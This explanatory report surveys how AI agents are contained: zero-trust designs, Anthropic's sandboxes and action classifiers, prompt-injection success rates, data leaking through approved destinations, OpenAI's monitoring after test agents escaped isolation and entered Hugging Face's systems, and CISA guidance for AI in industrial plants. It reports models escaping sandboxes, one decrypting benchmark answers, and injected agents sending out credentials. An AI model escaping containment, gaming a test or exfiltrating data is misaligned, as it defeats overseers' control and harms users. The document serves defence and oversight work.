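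To make wrong refusals less disruptive, Beyond Zero issues a challenge instead, which takes an employee a few seconds. An agent can't touch a security key, so the challenge goes to a person and the agent has to wait. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue after a block. It returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which also limits how often a hijacked agent can try to get past the blocks.

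Attackers can also target the model that judges an agent's actions. In November, Google released a preview of a tool in which a language model compares each action an agent proposes with the user's request and the company's written rules. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes an agent that reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete a finance team's drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. But the judge bases its decision partly on the conversation, so if that includes the document's text, an attacker could hide instructions for the judge there too. Google warns that verdicts may vary, and advises customers to try the tool without enforcement first and to keep their other controls.

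Roy and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. They say that a compromised specialist can refuse access but cannot grant it alone. But all the specialists use the same model, so text that compromises one might compromise several.

Beyond Zero has some protection against manipulation because its fast check uses prepared facts, not free text. But AI prepares those facts by reading documents and project records. A document could contain wording that causes the AI to classify it as routine, and someone who can edit the project system might give themselves an assignment that would justify the access they want. Valente and Zalewski do not discuss attacks on the reasoning engine.

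Cloudflare's approach leaves the judge less to decide. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes setting an agent's permissions when a task begins and only removing permissions after that. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor every night and compares it with the company's ledgers. Before the model sees the report, the system cuts off the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support. A note planted in a ledger then tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case, but the agent no longer has the access to do that.

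Nobody has to work out the agent's intentions, which Silverlock regards as a signal that attackers can influence. However, the agent needs a new task before it can contact support about a real problem it finds in the ledgers. Isolation, which Anthropic uses for its own agents, similarly limits what a wrong decision can affect.

Neither design settles what to do about an agent that serves a whole team. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, the agent must not give Bob an answer it worked out from Alice's files. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution. SalesGenie avoids the problem because only one employee is using it.

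### Watching the staff

Beyond Zero needs information about what everyone is working on, so it requires close monitoring of employees as well as agents. In another of Valente and Zalewski's examples, a system administrator logs in as usual but looks up basic questions about the system in another window. The software records this as a sign of risk. When a rapid series of powerful operations follows, it stops them and prompts the administrator to touch a security key.

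This could well be an intruder using stolen credentials. It could also be a new employee, or someone covering for a colleague, using an AI tool for unfamiliar work. For that person, a mistaken challenge would be a minor inconvenience, but a mistaken containment could stop them working and lead to an interview with their manager. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions without human review. They say that passing a challenge can lift some containments, but they don't explain how employees could see or correct their own risk scores.

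An organisation can collect less than this. Silverlock recommends recording the operations an agent performs, such as which records it read or changed, without keeping every prompt and response. Li and colleagues' software tracks the agent's processes but not the user's web browsing. Even a log limited to agents shows what their users asked them to do, so the organisation must still decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

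## How Anthropic isolates its own agents

In May 2026 Anthropic described three designs for isolating its agents, along with several of their failures, in *How we contain Claude across products*.

Anthropic distinguishes the chance of a failure from the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

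An agent can cause harm because a user asks for something dangerous, the model does something nobody requested, or an outsider attacks the agent through its files and tools. A limit on what the agent can reach works the same way in all three cases. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and one identified the benchmark its testers were using and decrypted the answers.

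### Approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. When it still asked before each command or file change, users approved about 93 per cent of the requests. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to requests because they receive so many.

Anthropic's later test, in which paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention than the 93 per cent approval rate. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them.

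*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without close review, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey service, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

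Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules they wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than approval of each action or review by a model. This is a reason for a vendor or administrator to set the boundary instead of each user.

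Some approval prompts also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

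### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. The agent can read files and change those in its project folder, but has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. The agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

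The case for safety depends on the design, which must limit access to both files and the network. An agent could send out any password it read if its network connection were open, and it could tamper with the system that confines it if it were able to change any file.

### Three products

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs the code Claude writes in a container, a sealed-off workspace on Anthropic's servers that lasts only for the session. Claude Code uses the sandbox and requires human approval for exceptions. Claude Cowork, which does office work on a user's computer, uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

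| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Temporary container | Sandbox with human approval | Virtual machine |
| Main protection | Keeps customers apart and guards Anthropic's servers | Guards the rest of the developer's computer | Guards the rest of the user's computer |
| What a hijacked agent could damage | The session's own files | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |
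| Judgement it needs from the user | None | Reading commands | None |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | The developer's attention | A slower start and less visibility for security staff |

Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Users can share a folder as read-only, as fully editable, or as editable without permission to delete. The last option would suit an agent that sorts a department's invoices, since the agent could still damage a file by mistake but couldn't delete it.

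Anthropic gave up some isolation to make Cowork more reliable. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out, so that only the code the agent executes stays in the machine. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls that code's access to files and the network. But the original design had no component outside the machine that could grant an exception, and Anthropic had presented this as an advantage over Claude Code, where a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

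### Matching isolation to the user

Anthropic argues that how strongly an agent is isolated should depend on whether the user can judge what it is about to do. Developers know what a delete command does, and many install software from strangers several times a week. An office worker can't be expected to interpret a line of code that finds and erases temporary files. Cowork therefore has a fixed boundary, while Claude Code lets users approve exceptions. The company also considers too much friction for experts a failure.

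Relying on developers to judge commands is a sensible starting point, but they may not pay attention to every command. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they let it work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this depends on users noticing the problem, which gets harder as commands grow longer or several agents work at once. Developers therefore also need a boundary that restricts the agent even when nobody is watching.

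In the imaginary company, the clerk who starts the invoice agent can tell whether a payment matches an invoice but probably can't tell whether a script is safe, so the company should ask its staff to approve payments and never scripts.

### What the model's own defences add

Claude Code's default classifier, which automatically reviews the agent's actions, caught about 83 per cent of those that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases from its own staff's sessions, and it missed about nine. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

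The reviewer works in two steps, and the second trades safety for convenience. The first, a fast check, missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 cases and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The second, a slower check, reconsiders whatever the first blocked. Adding it cut wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the two steps together missed 5.7 per cent.

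In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, is not permission to overwrite its history. To make the reviewer harder for the agent or an attacker to manipulate, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. Anthropic says the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for anyone who really does check every action.

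For prompt injection, Anthropic reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be higher:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

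Rounding alone could explain the difference between the two measured figures, since a true rate of 0.06 per cent rounds to 0.1 and gives 5.8 per cent after 100 attempts.

Repeated attempts also aren't independent, because a model that reliably resists one kind of attack will resist it again. Suppose attacks never work in 95 per cent of the test scenarios and work 2 per cent of the time in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1 per cent, but at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in only about 4.3 per cent of scenarios. However, the attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed.

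Even a 0.1 per cent success rate is high for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can send thousands of messages at almost no cost. If someone sent a malicious message to each of 5,000 employees with an AI assistant, about five would work on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be over 99 per cent. But the assistants share a model, so an attacker who sent everyone the same text might get no successes or a great many. One success may be enough if that assistant can reach the finance director's files.

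### Data leaving through a permitted destination

When it launched the sandbox, Anthropic wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its 2026 account is more cautious, largely because of failures in egress control, the rules on where a system may send data.

Cowork could contact only a list of approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a shared folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the component that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved address. Cowork now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

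Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness, because its rule on websites trusted Microsoft's own services. Clinton, writing two months later, seems to overlook this when he calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection because it leaves "nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything". Attackers can open accounts at many of the services a company would approve, so the rule has to cover the account as well as the address.

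Egress control also matters when the user passes on the attacker's instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to run a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes detected nothing unusual, because the user had entered the instruction. Only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

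### Trust before consent, and home-made parts

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, the program read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could contain an attacker's commands. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a folder like a request from the internet, which extends zero trust to files that programmers tend to trust because they are already on their own machine.

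In the incidents Anthropic describes, the standard isolation software worked and the company's own code failed. Anthropic attributes this to the years that skilled attackers have spent testing the standard software. The explanation is plausible, but there are only a few cases, and the custom code had a harder job. Virtual machine software enforces a well-defined boundary, whereas the component that checked Cowork's traffic had to decide which destinations were safe. A company can't easily buy software that makes this decision, because the answer depends on the company's own services. Anthropic's fix was another custom component, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the one that failed.

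### Isolation that blinded the customer's security software

Many companies run intrusion-detection software on every employee's computer. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single opaque program, and customers' security teams asked why. In May Anthropic offered logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but conceded that they were not the same as live monitoring.

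By July, according to Clinton, Cowork could send a record of every tool it used to the customer's monitoring system as it worked. The record includes the user's identity and, by default, the text of prompts, so a company should decide who may read it before turning the feature on. Cowork's activity still didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, which matters to customers that must show records to a regulator. An administrator can also cut off every user's connectors at once, even in sessions already in progress.

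### Local and remote connectors

A connector links an agent to another program or service, such as a mailbox or a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. Some run on the user's computer and others on a supplier's server.

A company can inspect a local connector's code and keep using the version it checked. But Anthropic moved local connectors out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer and partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine. A malicious local connector can do whatever other installed software can do, so administrators have to decide which connectors to allow.

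A remote connector can't do this kind of damage because it doesn't run on the user's computer. But its supplier, or an attacker who has broken into the supplier's systems, can change its behaviour at any time after the customer approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory, and advises customers to treat all others as untrusted and test them with fake data first.

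A connector that passes every malware test can still bring a web page with planted instructions into the model's context. Claude Code and Cowork can therefore inspect a connector's results before the model reads them, which adds some delay. Anthropic accepts the delay because a successful attack would appear in the logs only as a successful request by an authorised agent.

When Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, a component outside the sandbox adds a connector's credentials to each request, so an intruder in the sandbox finds none to steal. A hijacked agent can still use the connector during the session, so the customer has to limit what the connector can do. According to Clinton, administrators can let Cowork draft documents but not send them, or search records but not delete them.

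### The "Zero Trust for AI agents" guide

In May 2026 Anthropic also published a general guide for customers, announced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). It covers the threats to agents, a three-tier set of controls and an eight-phase plan for putting them in place. One of its main ideas is least agency, a term from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Least agency extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting what each of its tools can do, how often and where. A program that summarises email, for instance, should not be able to send or delete it.

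Sources differ on the tier names. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* both list Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The second set is probably right, because Pomerium quotes a sentence from the guide that ranks Advanced above Enterprise. A supplier that claims to meet "Advanced" should say which list it means, since that is the middle tier in one and the top tier in the other.

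| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Certificates that both sides check | Keys held in security hardware |
| Access | Fixed roles, with everything else refused | Rules that consider circumstances, with temporary extra access | A fresh decision on every action |
| Isolation | Each service accepts only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |
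| Response to incidents | Alerts that people sort through | Automatic containment | Prepared automatic responses |

Long-lived keys and shared passwords don't meet even the lowest tier's identity requirements, whether or not the organisation replaces them regularly. Those requirements would have ruled out the token the PocketOS agent found.

Judging by Pomerium's summary, the guide is less consistent about isolation and incident response. A separate sandbox for each agent appears only in the middle tier, although Anthropic's engineers put containment ahead of every other defence. A small firm that stops at the Foundation tier could therefore run an agent with no sandbox. The middle tier also includes automatic containment, but elsewhere the guide reserves containment decisions for people. For agents that can do serious damage in seconds, it would be better to let software pause them and have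 a person decide when they may resume.

### Impossible or merely tedious

The guide's best-known idea is a test for any control, "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Public reading notes on the guide, also titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, list rate limits, extra steps between systems and codes sent by text message among the controls that fail. These measures used to discourage attackers by wasting their time, but tedium doesn't deter an AI agent. Controls that pass include tying credentials to hardware and having no network connection at all.

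The test exposes weak controls quickly. Claude Code's automatic reviewer and training a model to resist injection both fail it, because each leaves attacks a small chance of success and an attacker can keep trying. Cowork's rule against unlisted addresses passes for those addresses, but it didn't stop data from leaving through an approved one.

However, some controls that the guide favours don't fully pass the test. It lists expiring tokens, but the thief in the earlier example needed eight minutes, so a token that lasts an hour would usually still have worked. The Identity Defined Security Alliance considers it stronger never to give the agent a credential, as in Cowork's remote sessions.

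The test also understates the cost of an attack. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, points out that attackers have to pay for the AI they use. That cost is modest when the target is valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK's hardest simulated company cost $168. But an attacker targeting thousands of small firms may skip the ones that take too much work.

Monitoring is worth keeping, even though a strict reader would exclude it for not making any attack impossible, because delaying an attacker helps only when somebody is watching.

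### A guide without sources

The same review calls the guide "a commercial" because it has no named authors and no references. The reviewer found the security advice competent but the history wrong. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST's model in 2020, leaving out Kindervag and the Jericho Forum. It also describes a single 2027 deadline for all US federal agencies to adopt zero trust, but there was never such a deadline.

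These errors don't affect the controls, many of which match what NIST and the Five Eyes agencies recommend. According to the reading notes, the guide names NIST, the NSA and OWASP. Anthropic offers it as a framework for customers' own evaluation, not as a guarantee of security. The lack of references is a bigger problem for its claims about how attackers behave, because readers can't trace those claims to any evidence.

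Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, since it filed the announcement under its product Claude Security and ended it with an invitation to start using it. The review also criticises the guide for attaching Claude Code tips to standard practices without explaining how to set up the features. Pomerium sells access controls, so its praise isn't impartial either.

*How we contain Claude across products* also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company argues there that the downside of not using agents is growing. It is still the more useful document, because Anthropic describes how its own products failed and what it changed. Anthropic has published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect it, but they can't check the 93 and 84 per cent figures.

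### OpenAI's safeguards after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

OpenAI still made its isolation much stricter. It now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict each model, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computers, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The model needs wider access to be useful at those later stages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour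 and on controls in the surrounding system.

The company also monitors far more activity. Under rules it announced in August, automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the covered work needs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

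The rule on pausing addresses a failure of judgement. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

OpenAI later replayed the July incident with the new monitoring in place. The system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents got out, and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying the incident.

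A second incident, on 20 September, was a better test. A model in training gained limited internet access, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

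Sabin reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic found in May that standard isolation software had held in its three products, but this is little evidence of how well the company contains models under test.

Most organisations can't copy OpenAI's ban on internet access because their agents need data from outside, such as incoming invoices. They can still adopt the rule that an agent stops when nobody can explain an alert, provided they have decided who may stop it and have tested the shutdown mechanism.

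## AI in industrial control systems: the December 2025 principles

Water plants, power grids and factories run on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Halting an AI agent whenever nobody can explain an alert suits an office, where a halt usually loses a few hours' work, but at a water plant it can leave a town without water pressure.

The main official advice on using AI in industrial control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. The advice is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

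### Why a plant differs from an office

Industrial equipment often runs for decades, and much of it was built before anyone expected it to be online. Many controllers, the small computers that switch pumps and valves, can't check who sent a command. Most operational networks have neither authentication nor encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Even an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline, and a patch may have to wait months for a maintenance shutdown.

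The five bodies call the blanket use of office-style zero trust in plants "neither reasonable nor feasible". They recommend enforcing it around the old devices instead. For example, an engineer who wants to change a pump's program from home first connects to a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only entrance for remote users. The jump host requires a second proof of identity, limits the length of the session and records it. A firewall then lets the engineer reach only one part of the plant. The controller still accepts any command it receives, so the protection fails if someone finds another way in.

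Plants also have different priorities from offices. "Safety is paramount" is the first principle in *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, an earlier joint document whose signatories include German, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean agencies. A policy decision point in an office should refuse a request it can't verify, but refusing a plant operator during an emergency could injure someone. CISA and its partners therefore treat emergency access as non-negotiable, and suggest short-lived "break-glass" accounts that leave a detailed record. They also prefer signing messages to encrypting them, because an expired certificate then doesn't have to stop the process.

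Containing an attack involves a similar choice. A plant may do best to shut down and accept the financial loss if intruders reach the safety network, but may do better to keep running if they reach only a disconnected engineering computer.

### What the four principles ask

The first principle is to understand AI, including the ways it fails. A model may become less accurate as the plant changes, and a language model may invent a reading. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. CISA and its partners want operators to train people to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

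The principles also recommend that operators compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a utility has 200 pumps, two of which will fail next month. A model that catches both and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones will raise about 12 alarms, of which 10 are false. If the first few turn out to be false, staff may ignore the rest.

The second principle is to ask whether the plant needs AI. Operators should first look for an established tool that does the job, and weigh an AI model's benefits against its cost, its complexity and the new equipment it requires. In the agencies' example, a hypothetical operator of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety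 decisions.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may also acquire it without choosing to. These devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of the AI in the contract, ask whether it can run on site, and keep the ability to switch it off.

The third principle covers governance. Operators should assign responsibilities, test the model away from the live plant, and then test it with real hardware before using it in production. The agencies concede that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. They still refer operators to ETSI's work as the closest available guidance.

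The fourth principle covers oversight and failure. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log the model's actions under a separate identity, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies say people are responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use.

The principles do not specify how accurate a model must be or how far it may act alone. The agencies advise operators to "limit" active control without a person involved, which still allows some. That flexibility is reasonable across industries as different as dams and car factories, but it requires operators to use their own judgement, and they may have little time to do so. Small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water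 Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

### Data out, no commands back

Much of the value of AI in a plant comes from analysing readings, which doesn't require access to the machinery. The agencies therefore prefer an arrangement in which the plant pushes data out:

1. Controllers send their readings to a database inside the plant's network.
2. A server inside the plant copies selected readings to a buffer between the plant and the office network.
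3. The AI system reads from the buffer and has no connection to the plant.
4. An engineer considers the model's advice and makes any change through the plant's own controls.

A data diode, whose hardware passes signals in only one direction, can enforce the second step. An attacker who takes over the AI system then cannot send commands back through that link. A firewall can impose the same rule in software, but a configuration error can undo it.

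Network diagrams and descriptions of a plant's control logic stay useful to an attacker for years, so the agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. Routine readings can also reveal what a plant is doing, and a model trained on them may retain that information after the operator deletes the readings.

The diode can't stop an engineer from making a harmful change to the control system on a model's advice. A prompt injection in a maintenance report could lead a language model to recommend such a change, and false readings can have the same effect. In attacks on American controllers, intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and shutdown logic, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). A model fed from the same source would give bad advice, and the operators' screens would appear to confirm it.

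A one-way link protects only the route it sits on. Contractors may have installed a modem for remote maintenance, and the plant's software updates have to come in by some route, perhaps on a USB stick.

### A water utility and its pumps

An imaginary utility pumps water to a tower that supplies a town. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour on average and 200 at the morning peak. The tower holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the utility keeps the last 400 for firefighting. It wants a model to adjust the pump's speed every 15 minutes so that the tower fills when electricity is cheap.

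Before using an AI model to reduce pumping costs, an operator should find out what a timer and a level switch could achieve. If pumping costs £60,000 a year, and the timer would save £5,000 and the model £7,000, the model is worth only the extra £2,000, which would hardly cover the cost of testing it. A utility with dozens of pumps and electricity prices that change by the hour might have a much better case.

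| | Advice to an operator | Action within hard limits | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Proposes a pumping plan | Sets the speed within a range that the controller enforces | Sets the speed with nothing else to check it |
| Link to the plant | Data out only | Data out, one value back | Data and commands both ways |
| Main danger | The operator approves without checking | The limits are wrong, or a sensor is | Any error reaches the pump |
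| Safeguards | An independent reading and a short list of decisions | Fixed limits, a separate level switch, human approval to change the limits | A separate shutdown system and constant supervision |
| Fallback | The operator keeps to the usual schedule | The controller returns to the timer, or a crew runs the pump by hand | A complete second control system and staff ready to take over |

If the model only gives advice, the utility can keep the one-way link. But recommending a new pump speed every 15 minutes would require 96 decisions a day from the operator, which can cause approval fatigue. A single plan each evening, showing the expected water level hour by hour, would be something the operator could usefully check. Keeping the model advisory also preserves the staff's skills, because they still run the pump.

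To act within hard limits, the model needs a way to send commands into the plant. The utility could run the model inside the plant's network, or open a return channel that carries only the pump speed. Some newer controllers can restrict who may read or change each value, so the model could have permission to change only the pump speed. A fixed program in the controller would keep the water in the tower between a lower and an upper level whatever the model requested. It would also limit how often and how suddenly the pump speed changes, because an abrupt change between two acceptable speeds can still cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipes.

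The lower limit depends on the manual fallback. If the controller fails with the pump stopped, the tower must supply the town until a crew arrives:

lower limit = reserve + peak demand × time to reach the pump

With a crew an hour away, the limit is 400 + 200 × 1, or 600 cubic metres. If the crew needs 90 minutes at night, the limit rises to 700 cubic metres. A higher limit leaves the model less room to shift pumping to cheap hours, so a slow manual response reduces the savings as well as the safety margin.

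The limits also rely on the level sensor. A separate float switch, wired directly to the pump, would start or stop it even if the main sensor or the controller gave a false reading. Many controllers also have a key switch that the utility can turn to "run" to block unauthorised changes to the fixed program. Someone then has to visit the site to change the limits, which is a small inconvenience for the utility but prevents an attacker from changing them remotely.

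The utility has little reason to give the model direct control. To do so safely, it would need an independent system that could overrule the model and staff who could take over immediately, and by then it would have built the hard limits anyway. Even under the middle option, the utility should keep a model away from functions that protect life, such as the emergency shutdown or the dosing limits for chlorine.

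### Incidents in water, energy and manufacturing

The best recent evidence on the security of water systems comes from attacks that did not involve the plants' own AI. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency soon had reports from utilities in at least seven states, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers that were open to the internet, so operators could no longer monitor or control equipment. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

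CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month, most often through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). A jump host or data diode on the main connection would not have stopped attacks through those modems. The FBI noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so attackers who learned to enter one could enter others the same way.

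Manual operation limited the disruption in some communities. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack shut the well and treatment plant until operators restored service, while Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept water flowing by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Officials in each community said the water stayed safe. The comparison is rough because the harm also depended on which controllers each utility had and what those controllers did. Elsewhere, the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

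US agencies had warned in April about Iranian-affiliated attacks on the same kind of equipment, according to the EPA (2026). Two Iran-linked groups claimed the Minnesota attack, but by mid-August the government had not officially blamed anyone. The security firm Securin found 791 controllers of one of the affected models still reachable online on 17 November, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Securin sells security services, but anyone with a scanning tool can check that kind of count.

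Attackers used AI in an attack on a utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The industrial security company Dragos studied about 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse what they collected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026). They had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. Claude identified a server linked to the water controls as an important target and looked for a way in, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

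The attempt on the control systems failed, and Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques. Its evidence suggests that AI makes a plant easier to find for intruders who are already in the office network but wouldn't otherwise have known what to look for. This strengthens the case for separating the office and plant networks, including separate logins for each.

Less is documented about energy. CISA's July advisory named it among the sectors where Iranian-affiliated attackers had exploited controllers. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that an unnamed state official was still concerned that the summer's attacks had affected energy and transport. Iranian hackers got into the systems of the power producer Calpine as early as 2013, according to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, and Russia began cutting power in Ukraine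 by cyberattack in 2015. The FBI listed manufacturing among ARTEX's targets, but that doesn't show whether any production line stopped.

The evidence on how plants use AI is even weaker. CISA and its partners describe controllers that run small models to spot faults, models that predict maintenance needs, and language models that work on business networks with exported data. But they list "established and potential" uses together, so readers can't tell which are common. A day after publication, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, circulated the principles to utilities in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), but this is little evidence of how many utilities follow them.

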